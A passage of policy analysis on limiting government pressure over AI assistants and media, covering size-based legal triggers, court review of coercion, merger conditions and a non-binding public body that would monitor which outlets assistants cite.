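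Lawmakers can also choose triggers unrelated to opinion, such as the number of users, a share of searches or the ownership of an outlet. These can still be manipulated, though less easily than a finding that answers are slanted. The Texas law in *Moody* applied to platforms above a certain size, but its main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives, and the Supreme Court used Texas's own account of the law's purpose against the state. Courts should consider why lawmakers chose a threshold as well as the threshold itself.

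Court review works best when a regulator issues an order with written reasons, because a company that gives in earlier has nothing to appeal. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their power over other companies to punish a group's views, but someone still has to sue and produce evidence of the threat. Merger law could make such threats less useful by setting firm deadlines, requiring disclosure of every meeting between the companies and officials, and banning conditions on editorial content. If a merger would give one owner too much influence, the authority could block it or require the sale of an outlet, but could not accept a promise of friendlier coverage.

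Another option is a public body that monitors the main assistants but has no power to punish them or order changes. It could ask them the same questions each month and publish how often each one cites each outlet and which major arguments it omits. Because its reports could still be biased, it would also have to publish the questions and answers so that universities or newspapers could repeat the tests. A government that captured this body could make its reports misleading but would not gain control of what the assistants tell people.
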